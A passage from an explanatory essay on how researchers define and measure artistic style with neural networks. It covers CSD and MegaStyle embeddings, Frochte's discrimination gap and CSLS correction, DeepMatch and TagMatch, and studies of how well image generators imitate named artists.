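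According to ArtsJournal, more than half of Degas's art depicts dancers, rising to about two-thirds in his late career. The method of Timilsina and colleagues assumes that content has the same distribution in every group. If each group is one painter's work, it assumes that all painters depict dancers equally often, so it could account for Degas's extra dancers only by treating them as part of his style.

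According to Air & Space's *Degas and His Dancers*, Degas told the dealer Ambroise Vollard that his chief interest in dancers lay in "rendering movement and painting pretty clothes". If so, he chose dancers because they suited what he wanted to do with paint, and a bowl of fruit would give him much less opportunity to do it.

Some of Degas's traits don't depend on the ballet, however. The Met's *Edgar Degas (1834–1917)* notes that the girls in *Young Spartans Exercising*, an early painting with an ancient Greek subject, have the snub noses and immature bodies of "Montmartre types", like the dancers he painted later. This trait counts as style whether we compare Degas with other painters or compare his own pictures with each other, so it is a safer basis for comparison than the dancers themselves.

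Programs that learn from ordinary collections of paintings tend to pick up subject matter along with manner. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) found that a model associated trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than art historians did. *Style or Signature?* (2026), which tested how well programs classify 320 works by 32 artists into movements, cautions that its accuracy figures may partly reflect subject and composition, because Impressionist landscapes and Cubist still lifes differ in what they show as well as how they show it. Comparing artists only on portraits could avoid this problem, but it assumes that the choice of subject isn't part of style.

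The same thing happens when a program generates pictures. Lee and colleagues trained a model on the paintings of Nicholas Roerich, who mostly painted mountains. When they gave it a landscape of trees and fields to repaint, the model produced shapes like mountains. They count this as a failure, and it is one for someone who wants a picture of that landscape. Whether the model also failed to capture Roerich's style depends on whether mountains are part of that style.

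### When a relative definition is enough

A definition of style can be formal even if it depends on a human choice of which changes to allow. Once someone has written down the allowed changes, computing the answer takes no further judgement. Burrows's Delta also depends on which texts someone chooses for the collection, and people can still use it to identify authors.

This is good enough when the person using the definition is entitled to make the choice. Suppose a user gives an image generator a picture of a cat and asks for a train in the same style. *Only-Style* (2025) describes a tool that marks a patch of the new picture as "content leakage" if it resembles the cat more than the train. It then adjusts how strongly the cat picture influences the result, to carry over as much of the style as possible without parts of the cat. The user has asked for a train, so the cat is content, and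 nobody has a reason to object. Font designers can also make this choice, because they agree on the alphabet. A historian comparing how different painters handled the Annunciation can too, as long as the conclusions are only about how they handled it.

A formal definition isn't enough to settle a dispute over what counts as content. The publisher of the book cover could say that anyone may paint an empty room at dusk, so the room is content and the comparison should ignore it. The painter could reply that the room is as much a part of their work as the sunflower was of van Gogh's. Each position leads to a formal definition, and the two definitions may give the cover very different scores.

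The editor could compare the cover with the painter's work twice, once counting the subject and once ignoring it. If the cover is close even when the subject is ignored, the disagreement about the room hardly matters. If it is close only when the subject counts, the editor has to decide whether a painter can have a claim to a subject, and a more accurate program won't help with that decision.

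## Style as closeness in a learned space

To compare the book cover with the painter's work, the editor needs a score for how close two pictures are in style. Researchers now usually take the cosine similarity of embeddings from a network trained on groups of pictures they regard as sharing a style. The choice of training pictures determines what counts as style, so nobody has to write down a definition. The choice of allowed changes plays a similar role in programs that separate style from content.

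### The Contrastive Style Descriptor

In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024), Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues defined style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or a movement. Web captions often name the artist, so this definition let them collect many examples for their network, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD).

They began with 12 million captioned images and searched the captions for 5,600 tags naming artists, media or movements that people mention in prompts for image generators. They dropped any tag with more than 100,000 hits, such as "photograph", because it didn't indicate a distinct style. After merging near-duplicate images, they had 511,921 images and 3,840 tags. An image could have several tags, such as an artist and a movement.

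The network started as a copy of CLIP, which had already learned to match images with captions. Somepalli and colleagues then trained it further with two signals. The main one uses the tags. For an image i and another image j that shares at least one tag with it, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, the sum covers the other images in the same small batch, and τ is a constant (0.1) that magnifies differences. Suppose a Monet has a similarity of 0.6 to another Monet in the batch, and of 0.2 and 0.4 to two unrelated pictures. The fraction is then about 0.87 and the loss about 0.14. If the two Monets had a similarity of only 0.4, the fraction would fall to 0.47 and the loss would rise to 0.76. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which pulls pictures with a common tag together and pushes the rest apart.

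Any shared tag has the same effect. Training pulls together two pictures by different artists that share only the tag "impressionism" as strongly as it pulls together two Monets.

The other signal comes from altered copies of a single image, the method that von Kügelgen and colleagues studied. Somepalli and colleagues only flipped, rotated and resized the images. They left out colour distortion and blur, which would have taught the network to ignore both. A flipped picture of a dog still shows a dog, so this signal can't teach the network to ignore subject matter.

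They tested CSD on about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online collection. For each of 16,006 pictures, they looked for the closest match among the other 64,090 and checked whether it was by the same artist. The larger version of CSD was right 64.6 per cent of the time, against 59.4 for CLIP, 25.9 for Gram matrices and 0.09 for guessing. They also trained the smaller version on each signal alone. It was right 51.8 per cent of the time with the tags and 49.1 with the altered copies, both below unmodified CLIP at 52.2. With both signals it reached 56.2.

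CSD repeatedly confused the Impressionists Monet, Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, who all painted many landscapes, with one another. It also repeatedly confused the Cubists Picasso and Braque. It usually found the right movement even when it picked the wrong artist. In the terms used here, it captured general style more reliably than individual style.

### A score with thresholds

Finding the closest match only requires the similarities to be in the right order, but Somepalli and colleagues also proposed interpreting the score by itself. For each of 96 artists, they averaged the embeddings of the artist's paintings, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a painting in the style of" the artist, and measured how close the results were to the average. After looking through the images, they suggested that a score below 0.5 indicates that the artist's style is absent and one above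 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present.

They had some independent support for the lower figure. The fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski had a low score, and they learned afterwards of a report that his work was missing from this version's training data. The upper figure has less support. When asked for Warhol, the generator always produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and when asked for Klimt, it produced *The Kiss*. Such images score high, but they are closer to copies of one picture than to new works in a style.

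Subject matter also seems to have affected the results. When the prompt named only the artist, the closest picture in the collection was tagged with that artist's name 24.5 per cent of the time. When the prompt also asked for a woman, a house or a dog, the figure fell to 10.8, 6.4 and 4.9 per cent. The generator may have imitated artists less well on unfamiliar subjects, or CSD may have relied partly on the artists' usual subjects, and the results fit either explanation. Somepalli and colleagues found that artists who scored high without a set subject also tended to score high with one, and took this as a sign that CSD mostly measures style.

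They acknowledged the limits of the definition, which rests entirely on who made a picture, and hoped that others would try alternatives. This was the state of the field in 2024.

### Newer encoders

In *MegaStyle* (April 2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues objected to using artists' names as style labels. Van Gogh's pictures from a single period can look noticeably different from one another, so a network trained to treat them as one style learns a blurred representation of it. Gao and colleagues wanted pairs of pictures with the same style and different content, and generated them because such pairs are hard to find on the web.

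They had a vision-language model describe the style of 2 million images, covering colour, light, medium, texture and brushwork but not subject. They narrowed these to 170,000 varied descriptions, combined each with several descriptions of content, and had the generator Qwen-Image produce 1.4 million pictures. Two pictures count as sharing a style if they came from the same style description. The training loss works like CSD's, with an added term that brings each picture close to its description. They also used batches of 8,192 pictures, so that training had to separate each one from many others with similar colours.

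In their main test, the resulting network, MegaStyle-Encoder, found a picture in the same style 87.3 per cent of the time, against 45.6 per cent for CSD and 9.3 per cent for CLIP. Qwen-Image had generated both the training and the test pictures, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge could favour their network, so they also tested it on other collections. On pictures from a different generator, FLUX, MegaStyle-Encoder scored 22.7 per cent and CSD 14.2 per cent. On 275 real artworks in 40 styles, they scored 85 and 70 per cent, but that test used only one query for each style, so the scores represent 34 and 28 correct answers out of 40. MegaStyle-Encoder is probably better at matching a style described in words, but there is little evidence from real art.

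It also defines style differently from CSD. Under this definition, a painter who changed manner twice has three styles, and a subject the painter constantly returned to isn't part of any of them. An editor could still use it for the comparison that ignores subject matter, but it wasn't built to tell one artist from another.

In September, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 8 million images in *MegaStyle++*. They also spelled out their definition of a style as an overall identity in a few words, such as "Art Deco", plus its colours, lighting, texture, medium, brushwork and outlines. This definition leaves out how an artist draws a hand or arranges a room. The team trained no new network and scored their results with CSD and MegaStyle-Encoder.

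Other researchers have looked for style inside existing networks. *StyleDecoupler* (2026) starts with the embeddings of a network like CLIP, which mix style with content, and removes whatever matches a second network that mostly ignores style. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) compares another new representation with older ones on WikiArt. The new representation found a correct match 71.0 per cent of the time, against 68.1 for CLIP and 67.4 for CSD. CSD had lost its lead over CLIP, the network it was built from, so its advantage seems to depend on how the test is set up.

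### The discrimination gap

Researchers still widely use CSD to score how well generators imitate artists. They fix a few reference works for each artist, average a generated picture's similarity to them, and then average over all artists. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) asked whether a high score is evidence of a particular artist's style. If it is, the artist's own works should at least be closer to each other than to other artists' works.

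To check this, Frochte collected 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists from Wikimedia Commons, 10 to 27 per artist. Language and vision models screened the files. A person then inspected every image, removed copies of the same work, and cropped out frames and museum walls.

Let μₖⱼ be the median cosine similarity between the works of artist k and the works of artist j. When j is the same artist, the median covers all pairs of different works. The discrimination gap of artist k is

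gₖ = μₖₖ − maxⱼ≠ₖ μₖⱼ

The first term measures how similar the artist's works are to one another, and the second measures how similar they are to the nearest other artist's works. A negative gap means that the artist's works are, at the median, closer to at least one other artist's works than to one another.

The Russian landscape painters Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin are a clear example. Levitan's 20 works have a median similarity of 0.289 to each other and 0.319 to Shishkin's, so his gap is −0.030. Both men painted birch and pine forests with low horizons and deep views. Levitan used softer colour and looser brushwork, while Shishkin painted with botanical precision, but the median similarity doesn't reflect that difference.

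Some of the other negative gaps were:

| Artist | Similarity among own works | Closest other artist | Similarity to that artist's works | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kawanabe Kyōsai | 0.449 | Tōshūsai Sharaku | 0.534 | −0.085 |
| Gustave Doré | 0.263 | Francisco Goya | 0.330 | −0.066 |
| Frederic Leighton | 0.293 | John William Godward | 0.313 | −0.020 |
| Francisco de Zurbarán | 0.419 | Georges de La Tour | 0.427 | −0.008 |

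These figures also cast doubt on the fixed thresholds. If we treat Levitan's medians as averages, we can estimate how a picture would score against the average embedding of his 20 works, rescaled to length 1. Another genuine Levitan would typically score about 0.51 and a Shishkin about 0.56, or 0.29 and 0.32 without the rescaling. Either way, the real Levitan scores lower than the Shishkin, and near or below the threshold under which his style is supposed to be absent.

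The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists, or 22.5 per cent. Another 18 had a gap between 0 and 0.05, and only 12 reached 0.15. Frochte also compared random pairs of works. For the 20 artists with a negative gap, two works by the artist were more similar than a work by the artist and one by the closest competitor only 47 per cent of the time, which is about chance. For the other 69 artists, the figure was 69 per cent.

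The overall rate is more reliable than any single name on the list. With so few works for each artist, the 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely below zero for only three of the 20, and Levitan isn't one of them. When Frochte replaced the median with the mean, a quartile or another summary, the number of failures ranged from 13 to 31, and between a third and nearly half of the names changed. Frochte therefore treats the named pairs as illustrations.

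A negative gap shows only that the score can't distinguish two painters, which is a problem for anyone claiming that a picture imitates one of them in particular. It isn't necessarily an error in the network, because two painters of one school may look very much alike to people too.

### Why the failure rate rises with more artists

Suppose an artist's works have a median similarity of 0.40 to each other, and the closest of ten other artists reaches 0.36, so the gap is 0.04. Adding an eleventh artist at 0.30 changes nothing, because the formula uses only the closest competitor. Adding one at 0.43 makes the gap −0.03. Adding artists can never raise the gap, because the highest competing similarity can only rise or stay the same. It therefore can't reduce the number of failures, and it raises the failure rate unless most of the added artists are well separated themselves.

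Frochte measured this on two larger public collections by calculating the gap against random subsets of artists. On WikiArt, the failure rate rose from 4.7 per cent with 32 artists to 14.8 per cent with 128. On ArtBench-10, which partly overlaps with WikiArt, it rose from 11.3 per cent with 89 artists to 39.4 per cent with all 1,639. A reported failure rate of 15 per cent therefore means little without the number of artists.

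The failure rate also depends on how many works represent each artist. Small sets of works make the medians noisy, and the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be too large. With 89 artists and ten works each, the failure rate was between 19 and 28 per cent on all three collections. With all available works, it fell to about 12 per cent on WikiArt and 11 per cent on ArtBench-10. The mix of traditions matters too, because an artist who is the only representative of a tradition has no close rival to be confused with. When Frochte drew 128 artists from one style class of ArtBench-10, 25.9 per cent failed, against 13.6 per cent when the 128 came from ten classes.

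So whoever assembles the reference set can make a painter look more distinctive by leaving out their closest colleagues. Frochte removed the closest competitor of each of the 15 artists with the most negative gaps, and six gaps became positive. Levitan's stayed negative even without Shishkin, because another artist's works were also closer than his own.

### Crowding, technique and tradition

Frochte traced the failures to three causes, which need different remedies.

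One is crowding in the embedding space. Goya's works in the collection are all etchings, and they have a median similarity of 0.745 to each other. A compact group like this can also be moderately close to many scattered ones, and Goya turned out to be the closest competitor of seven different artists. Frochte corrected for crowding with a method from machine translation called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. If s(x, A) is the average similarity of picture x to the works of artist A, the corrected score is

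CSLS(x, A) = 2 s(x, A) − r(x) − (average of r over A's works)

where r is a picture's average similarity to its 15 nearest neighbours in the whole collection. Pictures in crowded areas have a high r, so the formula marks them down.

Suppose a picture has an average similarity of 0.40 to a compact group A and 0.38 to a scattered group B. The picture's r is 0.50, and the average r is 0.75 for A's works and 0.50 for B's. The corrected scores are 2 × 0.40 − 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.45 for A and 2 × 0.38 − 0.50 − 0.50 = −0.24 for B, so B is now the better match.

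Frochte tested the correction on gaps calculated from these average similarities, which are less noisy than single pairs. The uncorrected score failed for 12 of the 89 artists and the corrected score for 4. On WikiArt the failures fell from 10 to 3, and on ArtBench-10 from 479 to 298. A simpler correction, which subtracts a picture's score for the strongest rival artist, worked about as well on the first two collections. Levitan's gap became positive under CSLS, but barely, at 0.001. The corrected score has no meaning outside its reference collection, so nobody can compare values from two collections or calculate one for a single picture on its own.

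Technique is the second cause. Of the 89 artists, 62 appear in the collection with more than one technique, such as oil paint and etching. Two works by the same artist had an average similarity of 0.496 if the technique was the same and 0.366 if it differed, so artists who use several techniques look less consistent. CSLS isn't designed to correct for this, and a single adjustment for each pair of techniques didn't help either. Choosing reference works by technique did help. Among the 67 artists with at least ten paintings, 15 failed when Frochte used all their works and 9 failed with only the paintings, although smaller sets usually make results worse. Frochte therefore recommends a separate reference set for each technique.

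The remaining cause is shared tradition, and none of the corrections removed it. After CSLS, the gaps for Kyōsai, Zurbarán, Leighton and Klimt were still negative, and Zurbarán's closest competitor was now his fellow Spaniard Velázquez. Frochte suggests that CSD's training may contribute, because it pulls together any two pictures that share a movement or a medium. That can't be the whole explanation, since three networks trained without style tags also failed for some artists. CLIP failed for 14 artists with the uncorrected score and 2 with CSLS, SigLIP for 12 and 2, and DINOv2 for 40 and 18.

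*Style or Signature?* gives similar evidence about general style. A program using CLIP embeddings named the right artist for only 24 per cent of Cubist works and 40 per cent of Impressionist ones, but for 71 per cent of Abstract Expressionist ones. When it had no other work by the same painter for comparison, it still placed 80 per cent of Cubist works in the right movement, but only 51 per cent of Surrealist ones. The Surrealist figure was 71 per cent when the painter's other works were available. Cubists are hard to tell apart because they share a visible form, whereas Surrealists share ideas more than a look. How well a network can distinguish an individual style therefore depends on the artist's movement.

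Frochte also tested whether the corrected score holds up on unfamiliar artists. The task was to decide whether two works were by the same person, using 17 artists left out of the collection that supplies the neighbours. The measure, known as AUC, is the chance that a pair by one artist scores higher than a pair by two artists, with 0.5 for guessing. When the two different artists were chosen at random, CSLS raised it from 0.891 to 0.905. When the second artist was the closest competitor, it rose from 0.709 to 0.737, a bigger gain that still leaves many errors. (Agreement with people is a separate matter: in *World Editing* (2026), CSD reached an AUC of only 0.54 against the majority view of nine raters on whether game textures matched a game's art style.)

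### Portraits only

Matching the reference works by subject as well as technique made the results worse when Frochte tried it on portraits, the largest genre in WikiArt. Among the 99 artists with enough portraits, the number of negative gaps rose from 10 to 17.

Frochte's explanation is that subject is part of what distinguishes one painter from another. When all the paintings are portraits, the similarity between different artists' work grows faster than the similarity within each artist's work. Portrait-only sets are also smaller, which tends to raise the failure rate. Frochte calls the resulting advice, to keep the same technique but mix subjects, a well-supported hypothesis rather than a rule.

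This fits Goodman's argument that subject can belong to style. If the editor ignores subject, the comparison is fairer to the publisher but loses some of the evidence that would distinguish the painter from others with a similar palette and touch.

### Generated pictures

All of these results concern authentic works, so Frochte also tested generated ones. Frochte took four artists with large positive gaps and four with negative gaps, drew six works by each at random, and wrote a prompt for each work that named the artist and the technique and described the motif. Four generators (Seedream 5.5, FLUX 3, Kling 3 Omni and Nano Banana 2) then made one picture for each prompt. This gave 187 pictures, after excluding five cases in which the generator refused or the picture showed a frame. Frochte scored each picture against all 89 artists with the uncorrected similarity and noted whether the artist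 named in the prompt scored highest.

| Artist | Gap | Original works ranked first | Generated pictures ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goya | 0.255 | 6 of 6 | 23 of 23 |
| Sharaku | 0.193 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Frans Hals | 0.200 | 5 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| John Atkinson Grimshaw | 0.268 | 6 of 6 | 20 of 24 |
| Levitan | −0.030 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Zurbarán | −0.008 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 23 |
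| Kyōsai | −0.085 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 21 |
| Doré | −0.066 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

The intended artist came first for 88 of 95 pictures when the gap was positive and for 1 of 92 when it was negative. The second figure reflects the score and is weak evidence that generators can't imitate these four artists, because the artists' own works did hardly better, with 2 of 24 in first place.

The pictures were mostly assigned to the rival that the gap had identified. Shishkin ranked first for 19 of the 24 Levitan pictures, Sharaku for 15 of the 21 Kyōsai pictures, and La Tour for 12 of the 23 made for Zurbarán. CSLS made the gaps of Levitan and Doré positive but barely changed the totals, which became 82 of 95 and 3 of 92.

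Doré's pictures show the effect of technique. His six works were three prints or drawings and three oil paintings. His median rank among the 89 artists was 4.5 for pictures based on the works on paper and 27.5 for pictures based on the paintings, although the prompts used the same name each time.

The eight artists come from the two ends of the range, and the four successes all had gaps above 0.19. Most of the 89 artists lie in between, where the test gives no direct evidence.

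### Leaving out Goya's name

Goya's perfect score looks like the best result in the table. To check it, Frochte generated the Goya pictures again with three of the models, using prompts that gave only the technique and the motif, without Goya's name. Goya still came first for all 18 pictures.

Besides Goya and the Japanese printmakers, only Piranesi and Posada are represented in the collection mainly by prints. A high score for Goya therefore shows that a picture looks like an etching, and an etching by someone who had never seen his work would also score high. Hals, who shares oil paint with most of the collection, ranked first for 16 of 18 pictures when the prompt included his name and for 10 of 18 when it gave only technique and motif.

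A positive gap is therefore necessary for trusting the score but not sufficient. Goya's gap was large because the reference set included few other etchers. The same weakness lets an editor make a painter look distinctive by leaving out the painter's colleagues.

### After fine-tuning

A generator may not have learned enough about an artist to imitate them from the name alone. Frochte therefore fine-tuned an older model, FLUX.1-dev, by training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each artist. The artists formed three pairs, each from a single tradition and each including one artist with a negative gap. The training pictures were different from the reference works. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that were closer to their own artist than to the other artist in the pair, out of 57 to 66 pictures in each case.

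| Artist with negative gap (and partner) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, scored with CSLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyōsai (Sharaku) | 0 | 3 | 73 |
| Leighton (Godward) | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Levitan (Shishkin) | 0 | 15 | 30 |

Every picture from the three partners' fine-tuned models was closer to its own artist. So with the uncorrected score, a picture from a model trained on Kyōsai almost always counted as a Sharaku, while a Sharaku never counted as a Kyōsai. CSLS fixed this for Kyōsai, helped a little with Levitan and did almost nothing for Leighton.

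We can't be sure how good the imitations were. Frochte thought that sample pictures had the artists' palette, composition and brushwork, but ran no blind comparison with viewers. Each model was trained only once, and three pairs are too few to estimate a rate.

### What the test leaves open

The gap needs at least two reference works, so we can't use it to check the common practice of scoring against a single image. CSD still mostly works for comparing two generators that imitate the same artist, if we score them against the same references. The artist's usual level cancels out, so the generator with the higher score still made pictures closer to the references. But we can't be sure why they are closer, since a generator can raise its score by moving towards the tradition or the medium instead of the artist.

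Frochte didn't test MegaStyle-Encoder, so these results don't show whether it would separate Levitan from Shishkin. The collection also largely lacks contemporary digital illustrators, which matters more here because they are the artists most likely to complain about a generated book cover. Frochte's starting list included many of them, but their work is mostly under copyright and so wasn't available on Wikimedia Commons.

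An editor could still run the same checks before trusting a score for the cover. The reference set should contain the painter's works in the same medium, with the usual range of subjects, and works by the colleagues most likely to be confused with the painter. If the painter's gap is negative or barely positive, a high score shows at most that the cover belongs to the painter's tradition, and Frochte would have people compare the cover with reference works. If the gap is comfortably positive, the editor could repeat the Goya check by asking the generator for the same cover without the painter's name. If that version scores just as high, the score probably reflects the medium and the subject. These checks don't settle whether any score should serve as a legal threshold.

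## Style as what makes an artist recognisable

Frochte's checks test whether a score can tell an artist from the closest rival. Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) had already based a definition of style on a similar question in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They argue that if a program can consistently pick out an artist's works from those of hundreds of others, the works must share something that sets them apart, which is the artist's unique style. By their definition, a generator has copied that style if the same program assigns a set of its pictures to the artist. They took from legal scholars the idea that a style can be a distinctive combination of ordinary elements.

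Moayeri and colleagues first tried comparing single pictures. They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 the titles of 1,500 works by van Gogh and measured how similar each result was to the real work. Hardly any came close to duplicating the original, but van Gogh's style often appeared in pictures that did not resemble any particular work. They concluded that a style belongs to a body of work, so their test compares sets of pictures.

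This is awkward for the editor, who has only one cover. The editor could generate twenty more covers from the same prompt and test them all, but the result would describe the prompt and the generator more than the disputed cover.

### A classifier and a vote

Moayeri and colleagues collected about 91,000 works from WikiArt by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works. Their first method, DeepMatch, turns every picture into a CLIP embedding and trains a small network on 80 per cent of the works to predict the artist. The network then predicts an artist for each picture in a new set. If it predicts the same artist for at least half of the pictures, DeepMatch assigns the set to that artist. Otherwise it assigns the set to nobody.

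On the works left out of training, the network named the right artist for 72.8 per cent of pictures, against 0.3 per cent for guessing. After the vote, DeepMatch recognised 89.3 per cent of the artists. The second figure is higher because scattered mistakes don't change the result of the vote, as when the network gets 11 of a painter's 20 pictures right and spreads the other nine among various artists.

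Artists near the threshold can pass or fail the vote by chance. If the errors are independent, an artist whose works the network recognises 60 per cent of the time would pass a vote over 20 pictures about 87 per cent of the time, and one at 45 per cent would pass about 41 per cent of the time. Moayeri and colleagues report that most of the artists who failed fell only slightly short.

DeepMatch also did better than CSD at finding other works by the same artist, with an AUC of 0.979 against 0.891. It had the advantage of training on these artists, while CSD is meant for any picture. This training is partly intended, because DeepMatch has to learn what separates Manet from Monet. Retraining it to include a new artist takes a few minutes.

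### Combinations of tags

DeepMatch gives no reasons for its answers, which would limit its use in a dispute. The second method, TagMatch, describes each picture with tags from a list of 260 covering 16 aspects of art, such as colour, brushwork, medium and background. CLIP measures how well each tag fits the picture, and the program keeps a tag only if it fits much better than the others for the same aspect. This leaves about six tags per picture.

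No single tag is unique to one artist. About 40 per cent of the artists often use simple colours, for example, but only 15 per cent often combine them with an Impressionist style. TagMatch therefore looks for longer combinations of tags, and counts a combination as an artist's habit if it occurs in at least three of the artist's works.

Suppose there are four painters with five works each, and we use only three tags. The table shows how many of each painter's works have each combination of tags.

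| Combination | A | B | C | D | Painters with at least 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muted palette | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Living room | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Female figures | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Muted palette, living room | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Muted palette, female figures | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Living room, female figures | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

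All four painters like muted colours, living rooms and women, but only A regularly puts them together. That combination is A's signature.

Now take five generated pictures, four with all three tags and one with none. TagMatch goes through the combinations that the set shares with each painter, starting with the rarest. Each one scores the number of painters who have the habit, plus the difference between how often it occurs in the set and in the painter's works. For A, the full combination scores 1 + |0.8 − 0.6| = 1.2. The three pairs score 2.0, 2.2 and 2.2, so A's four rarest combinations average 1.9. For B, the best four are one pair (2.2) and three single tags (4.2 each), which average 3.7, and C and D get the same result. The lowest average wins, so the set goes to A. (The real program averages ten combinations.)

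The 260 tags form about 186 million combinations of four, so some will be unique to an artist by chance. Testing TagMatch on works it hasn't used is therefore much better evidence than the existence of signatures. It ranked the right artist first 61.6 per cent of the time and in its top five 82.5 per cent of the time.

Moayeri and colleagues also had three online workers check one tag on each of 1,000 pictures. A majority rejected the tag in 17 per cent of cases, and the workers were unanimous in only 51 per cent. If such errors are independent, all three tags in a combination would be right only about 57 per cent of the time. The study provides little evidence about tags that the program should have assigned but didn't.

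Even so, the editor could question individual tags in TagMatch's output, which isn't possible with an embedding. In the example, two of A's three tags describe subject matter. If the publisher objects that anyone may paint a woman in a living room, the editor can delete those tags and see whether the match still holds. Here it wouldn't, because the remaining tag is muted colours, which all four painters use.

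### What early generators could imitate

Moayeri and colleagues then prompted three generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney, with the names of the 372 artists and the titles of their works. On average, DeepMatch assigned the generated set to the intended artist for 20.2 per cent of artists. Sixteen artists had more than 75 per cent of their generated pictures recognised. Most of the ones named are as famous as van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but one is the living painter Jacek Yerka. Another 26 per cent of artists had fewer than 5 per cent of their generated pictures recognised.

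When the prompts asked for things like a bottle in a forest instead of using the titles of an artist's own works, the match rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent. CSD's matches dropped similarly, and in both cases some of the original matches may have come from subject matter.

A match could also be weak evidence of imitation if another human artist's work is just as close. Moayeri and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, unprecedented similarity. For each artist, they found the other artist whose works the network most often misclassified as that artist's, removed this rival from the list and retrained the network. They then tested the rival's works as if a generator had made them. The network assigned the rival's set to the original artist in only three cases. Whenever it had matched a generated set to an artist, its confidence was higher for that set than for the rival's works.

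An earlier test produced a much higher figure. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose 70 living artists who publish or sell their work online and prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "Artwork from" followed by each name. They then used CLIP to pick the best caption for each picture from the 70 prompts and three generic ones, such as "Digital Artwork". CLIP matched 81.0 per cent of the pictures to the right artist, compared with 8.6 per cent when they repeated the test with 70 random names.

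The 81 per cent is a share of pictures and the 20 per cent is a share of artists, so the two aren't directly comparable. The more important difference is that Casper and colleagues used CLIP to compare pictures with names, whereas DeepMatch learned from the artists' real works. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses CLIP to process its prompts, so the generator and the judge may make the same mistakes about what an artist's work looks like. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) gives a similar warning about using CLIP to check whether generated pictures have the style their prompts asked for. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP, used this way, did well on generated pictures and poorly on real art.

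Casper and colleagues also tested whether one real picture by each of 70 artists was closer to ten imitations of that artist than to 690 imitations of the others. The difference was statistically significant for 63 artists. When they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, it was still significant for 16, although their strict correction should have left almost none. Imitations of one artist resemble each other, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent images would. The gap between 63 and 16 still suggests that Stable Diffusion had learned something about most of these artists.

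### How many pictures a generator needs

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, tried to find the number of an artist's pictures that a generator must train on before it can imitate the artist. They call this the imitation threshold. The direct way to find it is to train the generator again and again with different numbers of pictures by the same artist, which would cost millions of dollars. They compared different artists within one generator instead:

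1. They took 400 classical and 400 modern artists and searched the captions of the generator's training pictures for their names. They used CSD to discard pictures that weren't in the artist's style.
2. They generated 1,000 pictures for each artist from five simple prompts and averaged their CSD similarity to the artist's training pictures.
3. They sorted the artists by number of training pictures and used a standard algorithm to find the first point where the similarity jumps.

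The jump came at 112 pictures for classical artists and 198 for modern ones in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, and at 185 and 241 in version 2.1. The journal version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), gives an overall range of 200 to 700 for artists and human faces together.

This assumes that if the generator had seen only 100 van Goghs, it would have imitated him as well as it imitates an obscure painter with 100 training pictures. Famous artists may differ in other ways, for example by having a more distinctive manner. The counts can also be badly wrong. Verma and colleagues found 19 pictures by Gustav Adolf Mossa under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa". They had an art expert rate imitations of 20 artists, and the ratings agreed with the threshold for 95 per cent of them, but that is one person's judgement. Because they used CSD, a rise in the score could mean that the generator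 had learned an artist's tradition rather than the artist's own style.

They suggest that a claim of imitation is less plausible if the artist's count is below the threshold. That can only apply to a generator that has not been fine-tuned, since fine-tuning needs far fewer pictures. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on about 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar images. A check of 10,000 of the remaining pictures found no paintings, though 71 contained other art or design, such as sculptures and logos. They then fine-tuned the generator on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists.

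In a study with 42 participants, people judged the fine-tuned generator's pictures closer to the artist's style than pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made from the artist's name alone in 76.2 per cent of comparisons. That share fell to 31.5 per cent when Stable Diffusion was combined with a method that copies style from a reference picture. So a generator that has seen hardly any art can learn to imitate a painter from a few dozen works, and keeping those works out of the original training data gives the painter little protection.

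### Newer generators

Adding an artist's name to a prompt doesn't always work as well in newer image generators. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, found that it often had little or no effect on style in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, even in a simple prompt. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data.

They therefore used four other generators to build a collection of 1.95 million pictures made with the names of 110 artists, and tested how well programs could recover the name from the picture. Long prompts made this harder. For one generator, SDXL, pictures made with and without the artist's name had an average similarity of 0.57 for simple prompts and 0.74 for complex ones, so adding the name changed the picture less when the prompt was complex.

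Their best programs also did better on a generator's pictures only if they had been trained on pictures from that generator. A program that had learned an artist's style should have recognised it wherever it appeared. Part of the reason this didn't happen may be that each generator imitates the artist differently, in which case identifying the artist named in a prompt is a different task from recognising the artist's style.

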